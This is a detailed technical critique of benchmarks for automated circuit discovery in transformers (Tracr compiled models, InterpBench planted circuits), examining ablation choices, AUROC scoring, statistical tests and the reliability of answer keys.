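Zero ablation suits Tracr models. Components the program does not need already output zero, so ablating them changes nothing. In a one-hot encoding, all zeros means that the variable has no value, so zero ablation removes the variable completely, even if it has the same value on every input.

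Resample ablation also leaves the unused components unchanged, but it differs in its effect on the edges that the program uses. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a pair of inputs for the proportion model. The clean input is y, x, z, x, w, for which the correct output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The other input is z, w, w, y, x.

| Edge | Value on the clean input | Value on the other input | Output after resample ablation |
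|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x` to the head's value | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1/5 |
| Position to the head's query | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | unchanged |

The second replacement swaps the positions for identical ones, so the edge looks unimportant. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the head can no longer select the right tokens, and the output changes.

A better search method would not solve this. ACDC removes an edge like this because removing it does not raise the error. SP removes the edge's source node if none of that node's other edges matter, because the mask penalty adds to the loss for every node kept. HISP scores a node 0 if its activation is the same on both inputs, whatever the gradient.

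The reversal model has more of these edges. Its first head and the MLP that follows it calculate the length of the list, and other steps calculate which position to copy from. If all the lists have the same length, these parts of the circuit have the same values on every input. Only the tokens differ, and they reach the output through the copying head. In a graph with separate nodes for a head's value and its output, this route has only three edges: from the tokens to the value, from the value to the head's output, and from there to the model's output.

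If ACDC found only these three edges before it returned the full graph, the area under its stepped curve would be 3/15 = 0.2, which is exactly its score for reversal. ACDC would then have made no false discoveries, and its low score would come from the 12 edges that the ablation could not reveal. Joining the same points with straight lines instead of steps would give a score of 0.6.

One weakness of this account is that Conmy and colleagues randomized the position embeddings in the corrupted runs, so ACDC should have found more than three edges. Either the match with 3/15 is a coincidence, or the randomization did not have the intended effect in the runs that produced this score. Even if it worked as intended, the randomization could not have revealed the edges that carry the length, because the model calculates the length from the number of tokens, regardless of their position embeddings.

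The score for proportion does not fit the same pattern. That circuit has 10 edges, so finding some of them and no wrong ones would give a multiple of 0.1. ACDC scored 0.679, so it presumably also returned some wrong edges.

HISP may have an additional problem with reversal. Each position in the list puts almost all its attention on one position, so the copying head is saturated and the gradient with respect to its query and key is close to zero. In the proportion model, the head usually spreads its attention equally over several tokens, so a small change in their scores shifts the weights. This may partly explain why HISP does better on proportion, although the vanishing gradient of the squared error affects both programs.

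ACDC's perfect scores with zero ablation depend on Tracr's design. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC found the right circuit at any threshold above zero. They presumably mean any in the range they tried, since a high enough threshold removes every edge. The threshold is easy to choose in a compiled model because edges outside the circuit have no effect, while zeroing an edge inside it usually ruins the output.

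Ordinary models do not have such a clear gap. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the same switch from resample to zero ablation lowered ACDC's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.539, measured against the circuit researchers had found by hand.

### Perfect scores with a different answer key

Miller and colleagues tested the same three methods on the same two programs, with two changes. First, they adapted SP and HISP to work on edges, which makes HISP nearly the same as EAP. Second, they changed the answer key to match resample ablation. In the proportion model, for example, they removed the edge from the input to the head because that edge carries only positions.

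With both changes, all three methods recovered both circuits perfectly. ACDC already worked on edges, so the finer masks can't explain its improvement, which must come from the new answer key or from other differences between the two experiments. For example, ACDC's original code counts some connections that Miller and colleagues' software leaves out, although the underlying graphs are equivalent. Whether it is legitimate to remove an edge that the program uses depends on what a circuit is supposed to be.

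These results suggest that the low scores of 2023 came mostly from the test itself. They also leave no way to rank the methods, because every method gets the maximum score once the answer key matches the ablation. Even gradient-based scoring does, although saturation can cause problems for gradients. Positions and list lengths do not differ between the inputs, so under Miller and colleagues' answer key for resample ablation, a method does not have to find the attention inputs where saturation would be worst.

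Both programs are also easy because Tracr computes each of their variables once and the model has no backup components. The tests therefore do not show how a method handles redundant edges, such as the two inputs to an OR gate.

### Edge Pruning and methods that work on neurons

Bhaskar and colleagues report that Edge Pruning, which learns a mask for every edge, also recovers both circuits perfectly. They followed Conmy and colleagues in using zero ablation, and ACDC has a perfect score in that setting too, so the result doesn't show that Edge Pruning is better than ACDC at finding these circuits.

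They also chose different settings for the two programs:

| Setting | Proportion | Reversal |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 720 | 6,000 |
| Target share of edges to remove | 0.92 | 1.02 |
| Target share of nodes to remove | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A target above 1 is impossible to reach, so the penalty favors removing more edges throughout training. For reversal, Bhaskar and colleagues at first struggled to set the penalty's learning rate and easily removed too few or too many edges. Training for more steps solved the problem, and a run still took less than five minutes.

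The correct circuits for these programs were known, but someone looking for an unknown circuit would not know which target to set or when to stop adjusting the penalty. The result therefore shows that some setting returns the right circuit, as an AUROC of 1 does.

The compiled models may also differ slightly between papers. Bhaskar and colleagues say the reversal model has three layers, but their diagram labels the copying head 3.0, which would put it in a fourth layer because they count from zero. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) also lists four layers for its reversal model. An extra layer would add unused components for a method to reject, though this is easy in a compiled model.

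*Circuit Compositions* tests a learned mask on a finer graph, in which the nodes are individual neurons. It uses four compiled programs on sequences of length four:

| Program | Layers | Dimensions of the residual stream | Did the mask recover every neuron in the circuit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 1 | 15 | yes |
| Reverse | 4 | 37 | yes |
| Swap | 6 | 74 | yes |
| Echo | 4 | 46 | reported only as fully faithful |

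The compiled echo model gives the right answer only 42% of the time because the RASP program is flawed. The circuit that the mask selects reproduces this behavior, including the errors. This is the right outcome, since a discovery method should find what the model does even where the model fails at the task. A researcher can therefore use a faulty program as a test, as long as the answer key comes from the compiled model.

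The answer key for these programs excludes the position of the start token. If a layer has a neuron that is active only at that position, *Circuit Compositions* treats the whole component as outside the circuit, so the perfect scores cover slightly less than the complete program.

Conmy and colleagues had already tried ACDC at this level of detail. They split the two compiled models into neurons and individual dimensions of the residual stream, and reported that ACDC found only the parts the programs use. The resulting graph was more compact than Lindner and colleagues' picture of the full residual stream. But Conmy and colleagues ran this experiment with different software, and their released code could not reproduce it at the time.

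Some discovery methods do not fit compiled models well. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) identify a circuit without patching. They collect the outputs of attention heads on examples that require the circuit and on similar examples that have no correct answer. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each output with a small number of learned features, and record the most active feature for each head and example. A head probably belongs to the circuit if many of its recorded features appear only on the examples that require the circuit.

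For IOI, the second set consists of sentences with three different names. But a compiled model has no inputs for a second set, because it uses its circuit on every input. O'Neill and Bui compared their method with ACDC, HISP and SP on IOI and two other language tasks, using circuits found by hand as the answer keys.

### Compiled models in recent work

Researchers still cite Tracr as a source of known circuits, but some now use it as a first step towards a more realistic test. Tan and colleagues, for example, used SIIT to train transformers to follow compiled TracrBench programs, then converted each compiled circuit into an answer key for the trained model. The answer key separates each head's query, key and value connections, so it is as detailed as the one Conmy and colleagues used.

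Of the 22 programs that had to be dropped, 21 produced trained transformers that failed to reproduce the programs' behavior on new inputs, and one did not compile within the time limit.

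## How well do the methods recover trained-in circuits?

On the 16 main InterpBench models, ACDC, EAP-IG and edgewise SP recover the planted circuits about equally well. Node SP, which masks whole nodes, does worse, and EAP does much worse than the rest. Gupta and colleagues see this as a much clearer result than the earlier comparison of SP and ACDC on compiled and hand-found circuits. Most of the ranking holds up, but EAP's last place may come partly from how they measured the model's output.

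### Five methods on 16 models

Each method was run at a range of settings on every model and scored by its AUROC on edges. EAP-IG averaged the gradient over 10 points.

The methods did not all use the same measure of how much the output changes:

| Methods | 14 classification tasks | 2 regression tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC, node SP, edgewise SP | KL divergence | L2 (Euclidean) distance |
| EAP, EAP-IG | cross-entropy | mean absolute error |

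Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. EAP cannot use the KL divergence because the gradient of the divergence is zero on the clean input. Each score is therefore for a method used with a particular measure, and a different measure might have changed it.

Gupta and colleagues plot the AUROCs and give numbers only for the comparisons between methods. Their effect size is the chance that a random score from one method is higher than a random score from the other, where 0.5 means no difference. The last column below comes from a check of their statistics, not from their paper.

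| Compared with ACDC | Chance that ACDC scores higher | Published p-value | p-value recalculated from the effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.910 | 0.00006 | 0.00008 |
| Node SP | 0.742 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG | 0.555 | 0.099 | 0.60 |
| Edgewise SP | 0.541 | 0.028 | 0.69 |

They conclude that ACDC is significantly better than EAP and both versions of SP, but not distinguishable from EAP-IG.

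### Checking the statistics

The two bottom rows appear to contain an error. ACDC's advantage over edgewise SP is smaller than its advantage over EAP-IG, yet only the smaller one is reported as significant. The Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney U-test, which Gupta and colleagues name as their test, could not produce this pattern with 16 scores per method, except perhaps if some scores were tied.

That test treats the two sets of scores as unrelated. Pairing each ACDC score with each edgewise SP score gives 16 × 16 = 256 pairs. If the methods were equally good, ACDC would win about 128 of these pairs, with a standard deviation of √(16 · 16 · 33/12) ≈ 26.5. It won 0.541 × 256 ≈ 138.5, only 0.4 standard deviations above 128, so the p-value should be about 0.69, not 0.028.

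The published p-values look like those of a paired test, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between two methods on each model, ranks the 16 differences by size, and adds up the ranks of the models on which the weaker method won. If there were no real difference, each model would be equally likely to favor either method, which gives 2¹⁶ = 65,536 equally likely patterns. Every exact p-value is therefore a whole number divided by 65,536, and five of the ten published values match such a fraction to the last printed digit:

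| Comparison | Published p-value | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Edgewise SP and EAP | 0.000031 | 2/65,536 |
| ACDC and EAP | 0.000061 | 4/65,536 |
| Node SP and EAP | 0.000153 | 10/65,536 |
| ACDC and node SP | 0.000427 | 28/65,536 |
| Node SP and edgewise SP | 0.015503 | 1,016/65,536 |

The other five do not match any such fraction. Ties would explain the mismatch, because statistical software often switches to an approximation when two methods score exactly the same on some model.

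A paired test is better here because all the methods ran on the same models, and some models are harder than others. Pairing also explains the odd result for edgewise SP, since ACDC can score slightly higher on most models even though both methods' scores vary much more from one model to the next.

If the test was paired, the fractions also show how often the weaker method won. The smallest possible value, 2/65,536, occurs only when one method wins every time, so edgewise SP beat EAP on all 16 models. EAP beat ACDC on exactly one model, by the smallest of the 16 margins. Node SP beat ACDC on one to three models.

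With ten comparisons, though, a threshold of 0.05 is too generous, because the chance of at least one false alarm is much higher than 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.005. Six comparisons pass, namely the four that involve EAP and those of node SP with ACDC and with EAP-IG. ACDC's lead over edgewise SP does not pass. It would pass a looser correction that allows a small share of false findings, so there is some evidence for it, but Gupta and colleagues go too far when they conclude that ACDC is substantially better than both versions of SP. The effect of 0.541 is below the cutoff for a "small" effect on the scale they use.

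The paper also concludes that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC because the test found no significant difference between them. A test on 16 models can easily miss a modest difference, so this result doesn't establish whether the two methods are equally good.

The 16 models are also less varied than their descriptions suggest. In eight of them, all the circuit nodes have the same effect, to two decimals, under mean ablation. These circuits almost certainly contain just one node, an MLP. If so, half of the models have the same simple circuit, which runs from the input through one MLP to the output.

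### How much does node SP lose by choosing nodes?

On compiled models with zero ablation, only the conversion from nodes to edges kept node SP from a perfect score. That conversion should lower the score much less here. A transformer with two layers and four heads per layer has 54 edges if the input, the output, each head and each MLP count as one node. A circuit with one MLP uses two of these edges, one from the input to the MLP and one from the MLP to the output. If node SP selects exactly the right nodes, it returns one wrong edge, the direct connection from the input to the output. That is 1 of the 52 edges outside the circuit, so the AUROC can still reach 0.98.

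Node SP's low scores must therefore come mostly from selecting the wrong nodes, at least on the models with one-node circuits. Edgewise SP uses the same kind of training and scored higher than node SP in 64.5% of random pairings. This difference has a p-value of 0.016, which is above the stricter threshold, so the benefit of masking edges instead of nodes is uncertain on these models. In a later summary, Gupta describes subnetwork probing as the most computationally demanding of the methods and its results as underwhelming.

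### Why did EAP do so badly?

Gupta and colleagues suggest that EAP and SP may have done worse than ACDC because the models had very small gradients, possibly as a result of training to 100% accuracy.

Confident answers are one source of small gradients. Suppose a task has two possible answers, and let d be the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the wrong one. The model gives the right answer a probability of

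p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

and the gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to d is −(1 − p). If d is 7, then p is 0.9991 and the gradient is only about −0.0009. The better the model is at its task, the smaller the gradient becomes.

However, a small gradient does not necessarily make the ranking of edges wrong, and AUROC depends only on the ranking. On a given input, the factor 1 − p multiplies the score of every edge. If patching one edge would lower d by 3 and patching another would lower it by 0.5, accurate gradient estimates would give them scores of 0.0027 and 0.00045, which still ranks them correctly.

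The factor does matter when EAP averages its scores over the dataset. An input the model answers with a probability of 0.99 gets about 11 times as much weight as one it answers with 0.9991, so the ranking depends mostly on the inputs the model answers with the lowest probability. Tiny scores could also fall below every cutoff in a fixed list, which would make a good ranking look bad.

Saturation inside the network would do more damage because it would set some edges' scores to zero and leave the others unchanged. Gupta and colleagues do not say whether the small gradients they found came from confident answers or from saturation.

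Averaging gradients along a path helps with both problems. EAP-IG starts from the corrupted input, where the model confidently gives the answer to a different question. Suppose d rises evenly from −7 to 7 along the path. The gradient of the cross-entropy is about −1 at the corrupted end, where the model gives the right answer almost no probability, and about −0.0009 at the clean end. With 10 evenly spaced points, the average is −0.45, roughly 500 times the size of the gradient that EAP uses. Inputs that the model answers with near certainty then count about as much as the others. The path can also pass through states in which a neuron that is saturated at the clean end still responds.

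On these models, EAP-IG scored higher than EAP in 89% of random pairings (p = 0.0006). This shows that the clean-input gradient was a problem, but not whether the problem came from EAP or from the models.

The easiest test would be to run EAP again with the logit difference, d, as its measure, since the gradient of d with respect to itself is always 1. If EAP then did as well as EAP-IG, the cross-entropy caused its earlier, worse results. The published experiment already includes a weaker test. On the two regression tasks, EAP used the absolute error, whose slope does not shrink as the output approaches the correct value. If confident answers fully explained EAP's worse results, it should have done relatively well on those tasks.

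If the logit difference did not help, researchers could compare EAP's scores with the measured effects of patching each edge, both in InterpBench models and in ordinarily trained models of the same size. Poor estimates in both would point to a weakness of EAP, while poor estimates only in the InterpBench models would mean that the training method was responsible.

Gupta and colleagues call the benchmark a worst-case analysis, arguing that methods that cannot find accurate circuits in these small models will not give faithful results in the most advanced language models. This argument fails if the training used to plant the circuits produces gradients that ordinary models do not have.

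### A second planted IOI circuit

Some evidence comes from a 2025 benchmark that mainly tests methods on ordinary language models. It also includes a small transformer trained with a planted IOI circuit, following InterpBench's example. The benchmark uses the logit difference as its measure, so confident answers should not have weakened the gradients.

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| EAP-IG, path through activations | 0.81 |
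| EAP, mean ablation | 0.78 |
| EAP, learned constants as replacements | 0.77 |
| Uniform gradient sampling (learned edge mask) | 0.74 |
| EAP, corrupted inputs | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, path through inputs | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 |
| Random scores | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 |

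EAP does well here, scoring 0.73 with corrupted inputs. That is slightly more than the version of EAP-IG that blends the clean and corrupted inputs and recomputes everything after them. The other version blends the activations, layer by layer, and scores 0.81. Gupta and colleagues may have tested this second version, since they cite the work that introduced it. Even if they did, the gap of 0.08 is hard to reconcile with the results on their 16 models, where EAP was far behind.

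This fits the idea that the cross-entropy caused much of EAP's trouble. But the two experiments also differ in task and model, and results from a single model are not enough to tell whether the cross-entropy was responsible or to rank the methods at the top of the table. The random scores averaged 0.44 over three runs, against an expected value of 0.5, which gives a sense of the noise.

The bottom row is harder to explain because EAP only estimates the effects that exact patching measures, yet exact patching scored 0.28 and EAP 0.73. The benchmark paper notes that exact patching was run on fewer examples because it is slow. Too little data would make the edge scores noisier, but pure noise would give an AUROC of about 0.5, not 0.28. The paper also notes that patching edges one at a time may not predict the effect of changing several together, as with the OR gate.

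EAP's good score on this model cannot be due to agreement with the exact effects as the benchmark measured them. Information flow routes, a method that uses no patching, scored 0.71. It keeps an edge if the vector one node writes is very similar to the vector the next node reads, so it relies on correlation instead of intervention.

Integrated gradients raise the node method's score from 0.30 to 0.62. Plain node attribution patching, which is close to HISP, falls below the random scores. In this evaluation, a node counts as all of its outgoing edges, so every selected node adds many edges that the circuit does not use.

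### Trained circuits are harder for ACDC than compiled ones

Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on the compiled model for each task. ACDC did at least as well on the compiled model as on the trained one for almost every task when they scored nodes, and for 11 of the 16 tasks when they scored edges. They take this as a sign that circuits are harder to find in the trained models.

The evidence is fairly strong for nodes but weak for edges. If compiled and trained models were equally difficult and there were no ties, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 5 would occur by chance about 21% of the time.

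There are two reasons to expect some difference. First, the extra heads in the InterpBench models have small effects that are usually not exactly zero, unlike the effects of a compiled model's empty components. Second, ACDC uses KL divergence on most of these tasks, which measures changes in probability even when the answer stays the same. Gupta and colleagues trained the models to give correct answers under intervention but did not require any particular probabilities. A node outside the circuit can therefore change the model's confidence without changing its answer, and ACDC will keep the node's edges if the change exceeds the threshold.

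### Case 33

The most surprising result comes from Case 33, one of the simplest tasks, in which the model classifies each token's length as odd or even. Node SP, edgewise SP and EAP-IG all scored higher than ACDC on this model, and only EAP did not. Gupta and colleagues leave the explanation to future work.

The circuit should be easy to find. It is one of the eight that seem to contain a single MLP. Patching that MLP with its value from an input with a different answer always changed the output, while patching any single node outside the circuit had no effect on the answers. Replacing all the outside nodes with their averages at once reduced accuracy to 91.3%, so they have some joint influence, but several other models lost more accuracy in the same test.

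The circuit's shape alone can't explain this, because seven other models appear to have the same shape and none of them stands out in this way. The measure can't explain it either, since node SP and edgewise SP used the same KL divergence as ACDC and did better.

That leaves ACDC's search, in which an early mistake affects every later test. For example, if a node outside the circuit can partly replace the MLP, ACDC might remove the MLP's edge to the output first and then have to keep the other node's edge. A method that trains a mask over all the edges together can still recover from a bad start. Alternatively, the thresholds may have been too far apart, so that the circuits went from too large to too small. Running ACDC on this model with several search orders and more closely spaced thresholds would test both explanations, and a list of the edges it kept might be enough to choose between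 them.

### Planted-circuit tests that add little to the ranking

Not every comparison with a planted circuit runs the methods on a real network. *Causal-Bench*, an anonymous manuscript, reports that automated circuit discovery clearly beats activation patching, gradient attribution and ablation scanning at finding five planted components. But both the transformer and the methods are simulations. A formula gives the model's performance from the fraction f of circuit components that are present:

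performance = 1/(1 + e^(−8(f − 0.5))) + a little noise

The simulated circuit discovery repeatedly removes the least useful component until removing another would bring performance below 80% of the full model's. With four of the five components, the formula gives 93% of full performance, and with three it gives 70%. Apart from the noise, the procedure must therefore stop at four correct components, however many irrelevant ones the model started with. Finding four correct components, missing one and including no wrong ones gives an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.889. The manuscript reports this number for five of its six model sizes and presents it as evidence that circuit discovery scales well.

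The simulated gradient method is built to produce false positives by giving each component outside the circuit a 15% chance of a boost to its score. The resulting ranking reflects these design choices and is not evidence of how the real methods perform.

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) studies how to choose among the circuits that ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and edgewise SP return. It uses real planted circuits from InterpBench, but only for comparisons that involve no discovery, so it does not provide another set of recovery scores.

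### Which edges do the methods get wrong?

Two methods with the same AUROC can make quite different mistakes. In the 54-edge graph with a two-edge circuit, suppose one method ranks the first circuit edge at the top and the second in 12th place. Another method puts five wrong edges at the top, followed by both circuit edges:

| | Wrong edges ranked above each circuit edge | AUROC | Edges needed to include the whole circuit |
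|---|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0 and 10 | 0.904 | 12 |
| Method B | 5 and 5 | 0.904 | 7 |

Method A is better for identifying the top edge, but method B is better for recovering the complete circuit. With both methods, most of the edges in the smallest complete circuit are wrong, even though an AUROC of 0.904 looks good. The score is still high because five false edges are a small share of the 52 that the circuit does not use.

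AUROC penalizes omissions much more heavily. If a circuit has two edges and a method ranks one first and the other last, its AUROC is only 0.5. With circuits this small, the ranking of one edge can change the score by more than the difference between two methods.

Gupta and colleagues do not report which edges each method missed or wrongly included. They also do not separate connections to attention heads from connections to MLPs, or early layers from late ones. They merge each head's query, key and value inputs when scoring, so a method that finds the right head but the wrong input to it still gets full credit. The 2025 benchmark gives only one AUROC per method.

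*The Tangled Web They Weave* (Bleher, 2026) comes closest to an error analysis. It tested ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG on two tiny handcrafted networks in which the computation of every neuron is known. The networks are multilayer perceptrons with two hidden layers, not transformers, and they decide which quadrant of the plane a point lies in. Bleher compared the three methods' output with that of a new method instead of the handcrafted wiring, so the results measure agreement between methods rather than accuracy. The new method suppresses neurons by moving the input point and records which other neurons respond.

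Across 32 comparisons, the discovery methods kept 103 edges that the new method did not include. Of these, 68 started at a neuron that was inactive on all the clean inputs, and another 16 at one that was active on at most a fifth of them. When such a neuron outputs zero for the clean point, it may still respond to the corrupted point in another quadrant. Patching then adds a signal that was not there before, and the output changes.

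Whether these connections are mistakes depends on what the circuit is supposed to explain. For instance, they carry no information when the network classifies a point in the first quadrant, but the network may need them for points elsewhere. If so, they belong in an answer key for the whole program but not in one for the first quadrant alone.

The same experiment is also evidence that cross-entropy was not EAP's only problem. Bleher used the logit of the right quadrant minus the average of the others, so confident answers did not shrink the gradient. Even so, EAP recovered all the connections that the new method shared with the network's wiring in only four of eight sets of inputs, while EAP-IG with the same measure recovered them in all eight. Saturation may account for some of the misses, since the neurons in these networks output zero over part of their input range.

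Anyone could do a proper error analysis on InterpBench without training new models. Gupta and colleagues publish each model's weights and planted edges, so rerunning the methods and saving the edges they return would be enough.

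## Can the planted circuit be the wrong standard?

An error analysis on InterpBench would be only as accurate as the list of planted edges. If the list omits an edge that the trained model uses, a method that correctly finds this edge gets a false positive. If the list includes an edge that does nothing, a method that correctly rejects it gets a false negative.

### Ablations that training did not cover

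Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench models with resample ablation, then also checked the 16 main ones with mean and zero ablation. The results of mean-ablating one node at a time agreed with the planted circuits. Among nodes outside the circuits, the largest effect was in the frac_prevs model, where ablating one node changed the output on 9% of inputs.

By contrast, zero-ablating a single node outside the circuit could change the output in eight of the 16 models. The worst was Case 4, which computes the share of opening tokens so far minus the share of closing tokens. Its outside nodes had a median effect of 75%, and at least one of them changed the output every time. The highest effect for a circuit node was 97.8%, so ranking this model's nodes by zero ablation would put a node outside the circuit first.

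Constant outputs could explain this, since the strictness loss allows them and zero ablation removes them. Gupta and colleagues found that most of the outside nodes with large effects had small outputs that varied little. They give the example of a head in frac_prevs with an output size of 1.51 ± 0.55. But they also mention an exception they do not understand, an MLP in another model with a normalized output size of 1.33 ± 0.55. The normalization may make the two sizes incomparable, but these numbers alone do not distinguish the exception from the typical case.

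They concede that the planted circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable anyway. This is a good reply for constants, since a constant carries no information about the input. However, a method that uses zero ablation will still return edges that count as errors against the planted circuit.

The spam detector, Case 20, has the opposite problem. Its circuit seems to be a single MLP. Replacing the MLP's output with its value from another input always changed the answer, mean ablation changed it 22% of the time, and zero ablation never did. If the model still answers correctly without the MLP, the answer must also reach the output by another route.

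A simple model reproduces all three numbers. Suppose 22% of the inputs are spam, and the network answers "spam" when

7m + e > 0

where m comes from the MLP and e comes directly from the input embedding. Both are 1 for spam and −1 otherwise.

| Replacement for m | 7m + e on spam | 7m + e on other inputs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value from an input with the other answer | −6 | 6 | 100% |
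| Average, −0.56 | −2.92 | −4.92 | 22% |
| Zero | 1 | −1 | 0% |

Other networks could produce the same pattern, but in this one the direct edge from input to output carries the whole answer. None of the three losses would penalize this, because they patch only heads and MLPs, and a patched MLP always outweighs the embedding. A method that returned the direct edge would have found a real route, but the answer key for a one-MLP circuit doesn't include that edge.

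### Replacing everything outside the circuit at once

If the planted circuit does the task alone, the model should still work when an ablation replaces all the other nodes together. These are some of the results:

| Model | Largest effect of zeroing one outside node | Accuracy, all outside nodes mean-ablated | Accuracy, all outside nodes zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case 3 (frac_prevs) | 42.8% | 0% | 13.1% |
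| Case 4 (opening and closing tokens) | 100% | 52.5% | 24.8% |
| Case 8 (copying the input) | 0% | 63.2% | 63.4% |
| Case 21 (extracting unique tokens) | 10.7% | 88.9% | 54.4% |
| Case 36 (labeling emojis) | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Case 37 (reversing words) | 0% | 83.7% | 54.8% |

With mean ablation, 11 of the 14 classification models kept at least 80% accuracy. The two regression models, Cases 3 and 4, did much worse, although Anders and Garriga-Alonso had counted both among the five most robust.

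In Case 37, zeroing any one outside node changed no answers, but zeroing all of them made almost half of the answers wrong. Small shifts could have added up. If the right answer leads by 5 and each of eight nodes contributes 1 to that lead, the model can lose any one of them but not all eight. Backup behavior would produce the same result, and only that explanation would mean that the outside nodes take part in the computation.

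Gupta and colleagues reply that replacing many nodes at once can easily push activations outside their normal range, and that models found in the wild have the same problem. They also point out that they scored regression strictly, counting an output as wrong if it was off by 0.05 or more. With a looser tolerance, frac_prevs under mean ablation improves:

| Tolerance | Accuracy of frac_prevs |
|---|---|
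| Below 0.1 | close to 0% |
| 0.1 | 28.9% |
| 0.25 | 84.1% |
| 0.5 | 98.9% |

But the correct outputs of frac_prevs are fractions between 0 and 1, so these tolerances are very loose. A model that always outputs 0.5 is never off by more than 0.5. On random strings of five tokens drawn from a, b, c and x, a model that always outputs 0.25 would be within 0.25 of the right answer at 87.5% of positions, a higher percentage than the isolated circuit's.

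The near-zero accuracy at small tolerances is a better sign for the circuit. Errors scattered around zero would often be smaller than 0.05, so the lack of such small errors suggests that most outputs are shifted by a similar amount. The circuit might then compute the right fraction and add an offset. The correlation between its outputs and the correct fractions would show whether it does. However, mean ablation is supposed to preserve constant offsets, so it is unclear where the shift would come from.

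### Does the correct circuit depend on the ablation?

Imperfect training could explain these disagreements in trained models, but the same question arises in compiled models, whose weights implement the program exactly. For resample ablation, Miller and colleagues dropped an edge from their answer key for frac_prevs, the one that carries positions to the head. They conclude that a set of inputs defines a correct circuit only once the researcher has also chosen an ablation and a measure of the output.

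Matching the answer key to the ablation is fair to the search algorithms, which can't find an edge whose replacement changes nothing. But a key that lists only the edges an ablation can reveal can't be used to test whether the ablation reveals the mechanism. The head uses positions to determine which tokens come before the current one, so a description of the algorithm without them is incomplete. Varying the positions between the clean and corrupted runs, as Conmy and colleagues tried to do, would be better than deleting the positional edge from the key.

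Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, checked the answer keys themselves. They took the two compiled circuits and four hand-found ones and ran three statistical tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit alone should score higher than the full model on about half of the inputs (they allowed 40% to 60%).
- Independence: after an ablation removes the circuit, the scores of the remaining model should be statistically independent of the full model's scores.
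- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a path that the researchers added at random.

The paper lists the compiled circuits as passing all three tests. The circuit for continuing repeated sequences passes independence and minimality, and the IOI and greater-than circuits pass none. The docstring circuit passes minimality in the main results, but an appendix lists only the repeated-sequence and compiled circuits as passing that test.

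Two of the passes mean little for the compiled circuits. Shi and colleagues did not run the equivalence test on them, because the circuit and the full model perform identically by design. A perfect circuit would fail the test as they define it, because it ties with the model on every input and so scores higher than the model on 0% of them.

The independence test has a similar problem. A compiled model is almost exactly right on every input, so its score barely changes, and a constant score is independent of everything. The test would therefore probably have passed a wrong circuit too. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often these two tests miss a real failure, which matters because a circuit passes when the test finds no significant difference.

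The minimality test is more informative because it would detect planted edges that do nothing. Every edge of the compiled circuits passed, but the random paths used for comparison mostly run through empty components, so even a tiny effect would have been enough to pass. The position edges would still have failed under ordinary resample ablation, where they have no effect. Shi and colleagues do not state which ablation they used for these models, so their result does not show that the planted circuits are minimal under every ablation.

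### Planted nodes that do nothing

The InterpBench model that copies its input would fail a minimality test even with the ablation used in training, because at least one node in its circuit has no measurable effect. The circuit probably has two nodes, since the quartiles of the node effects are 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75, which software usually gives for a list of two values, 0 and 1. If so, ablating one node would change the answer every time, and ablating the other would never change it.

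An IIA of 100% does not rule out idle nodes in the planted circuit, because if changing a variable never affects the program's output, a node that does nothing matches the program perfectly. The idle node may accurately copy an idle step in the compiled program.

The zero-ablation results complicate this account because they give the same effect, 34.6%, for every circuit node in this model. The idle node may supply a constant that the model needs, or the results may cover only one of the two nodes.

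Idle nodes can greatly lower a method's AUROC even when nothing is wrong with its ranking. Suppose a circuit has four edges, two through a working node and two through an idle one. A method ranks the working edges first and gives all the other edges in the model the same score, because none of them has any effect. Its AUROC is (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5)/4 = 0.75 if the points on the ROC curve are joined with straight lines, and only 0.5 with the stepped curve that Conmy and colleagues used.

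However, dropping every node with a small effect from the answer key would remove real parts of the circuit. In the model that extracts unique tokens, the median effect of a circuit node is only 14%. Such a node may matter only for inputs with a repeated token, but the program depends on it for those inputs.

### From patched nodes to scored edges

Gupta and colleagues publish a list of the circuit's edges with each model and describe this ground truth as known by construction. But each training loss patches either whole heads and MLPs or nothing, so the construction works on nodes rather than individual edges. Presumably the edge labels come from the compiled program, with an edge between two nodes if the program passes a value between the steps they stand for. If so, the labels are inferred from the nodes' roles.

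Often this inference is sound, because patching nodes also constrains edges. Take the planted circuit

input → A → B → output

When training patches B, the output has to follow the new value of B regardless of what A contains. A direct edge from A to the output therefore can't be strong enough to change the answer.

The inference fails if outside nodes carry the same information, as in the backup case that Anders and Garriga-Alonso describe. For example, suppose A equals the input x, which is 0 or 1, and two outside nodes, C₁ and C₂, copy A. B outputs the majority value of A, C₁ and C₂, and the model outputs B.

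| Patched node | Output of the program | Output of the network |
|---|---|---|
| A | new value of A | new value of A, because C₁ and C₂ copy it |
| B | new value of B | new value of B |
| C₁ alone | x | x, because A and C₂ still agree |
| C₂ alone | x | x, because A and C₁ still agree |

This network has an IIA and an SIIA of 100%. Yet if an ablation sets C₁ and C₂ to the opposite value, they outvote A, and the planted circuit gives the wrong answer every time. If ACDC tests the edge from C₂ to B first, it removes that edge, then has to keep the edges to B from both A and C₁. Its final circuit has five edges and reproduces the model, but two of those edges, A → C₁ and C₁ → B, would count as false positives against the answer key.

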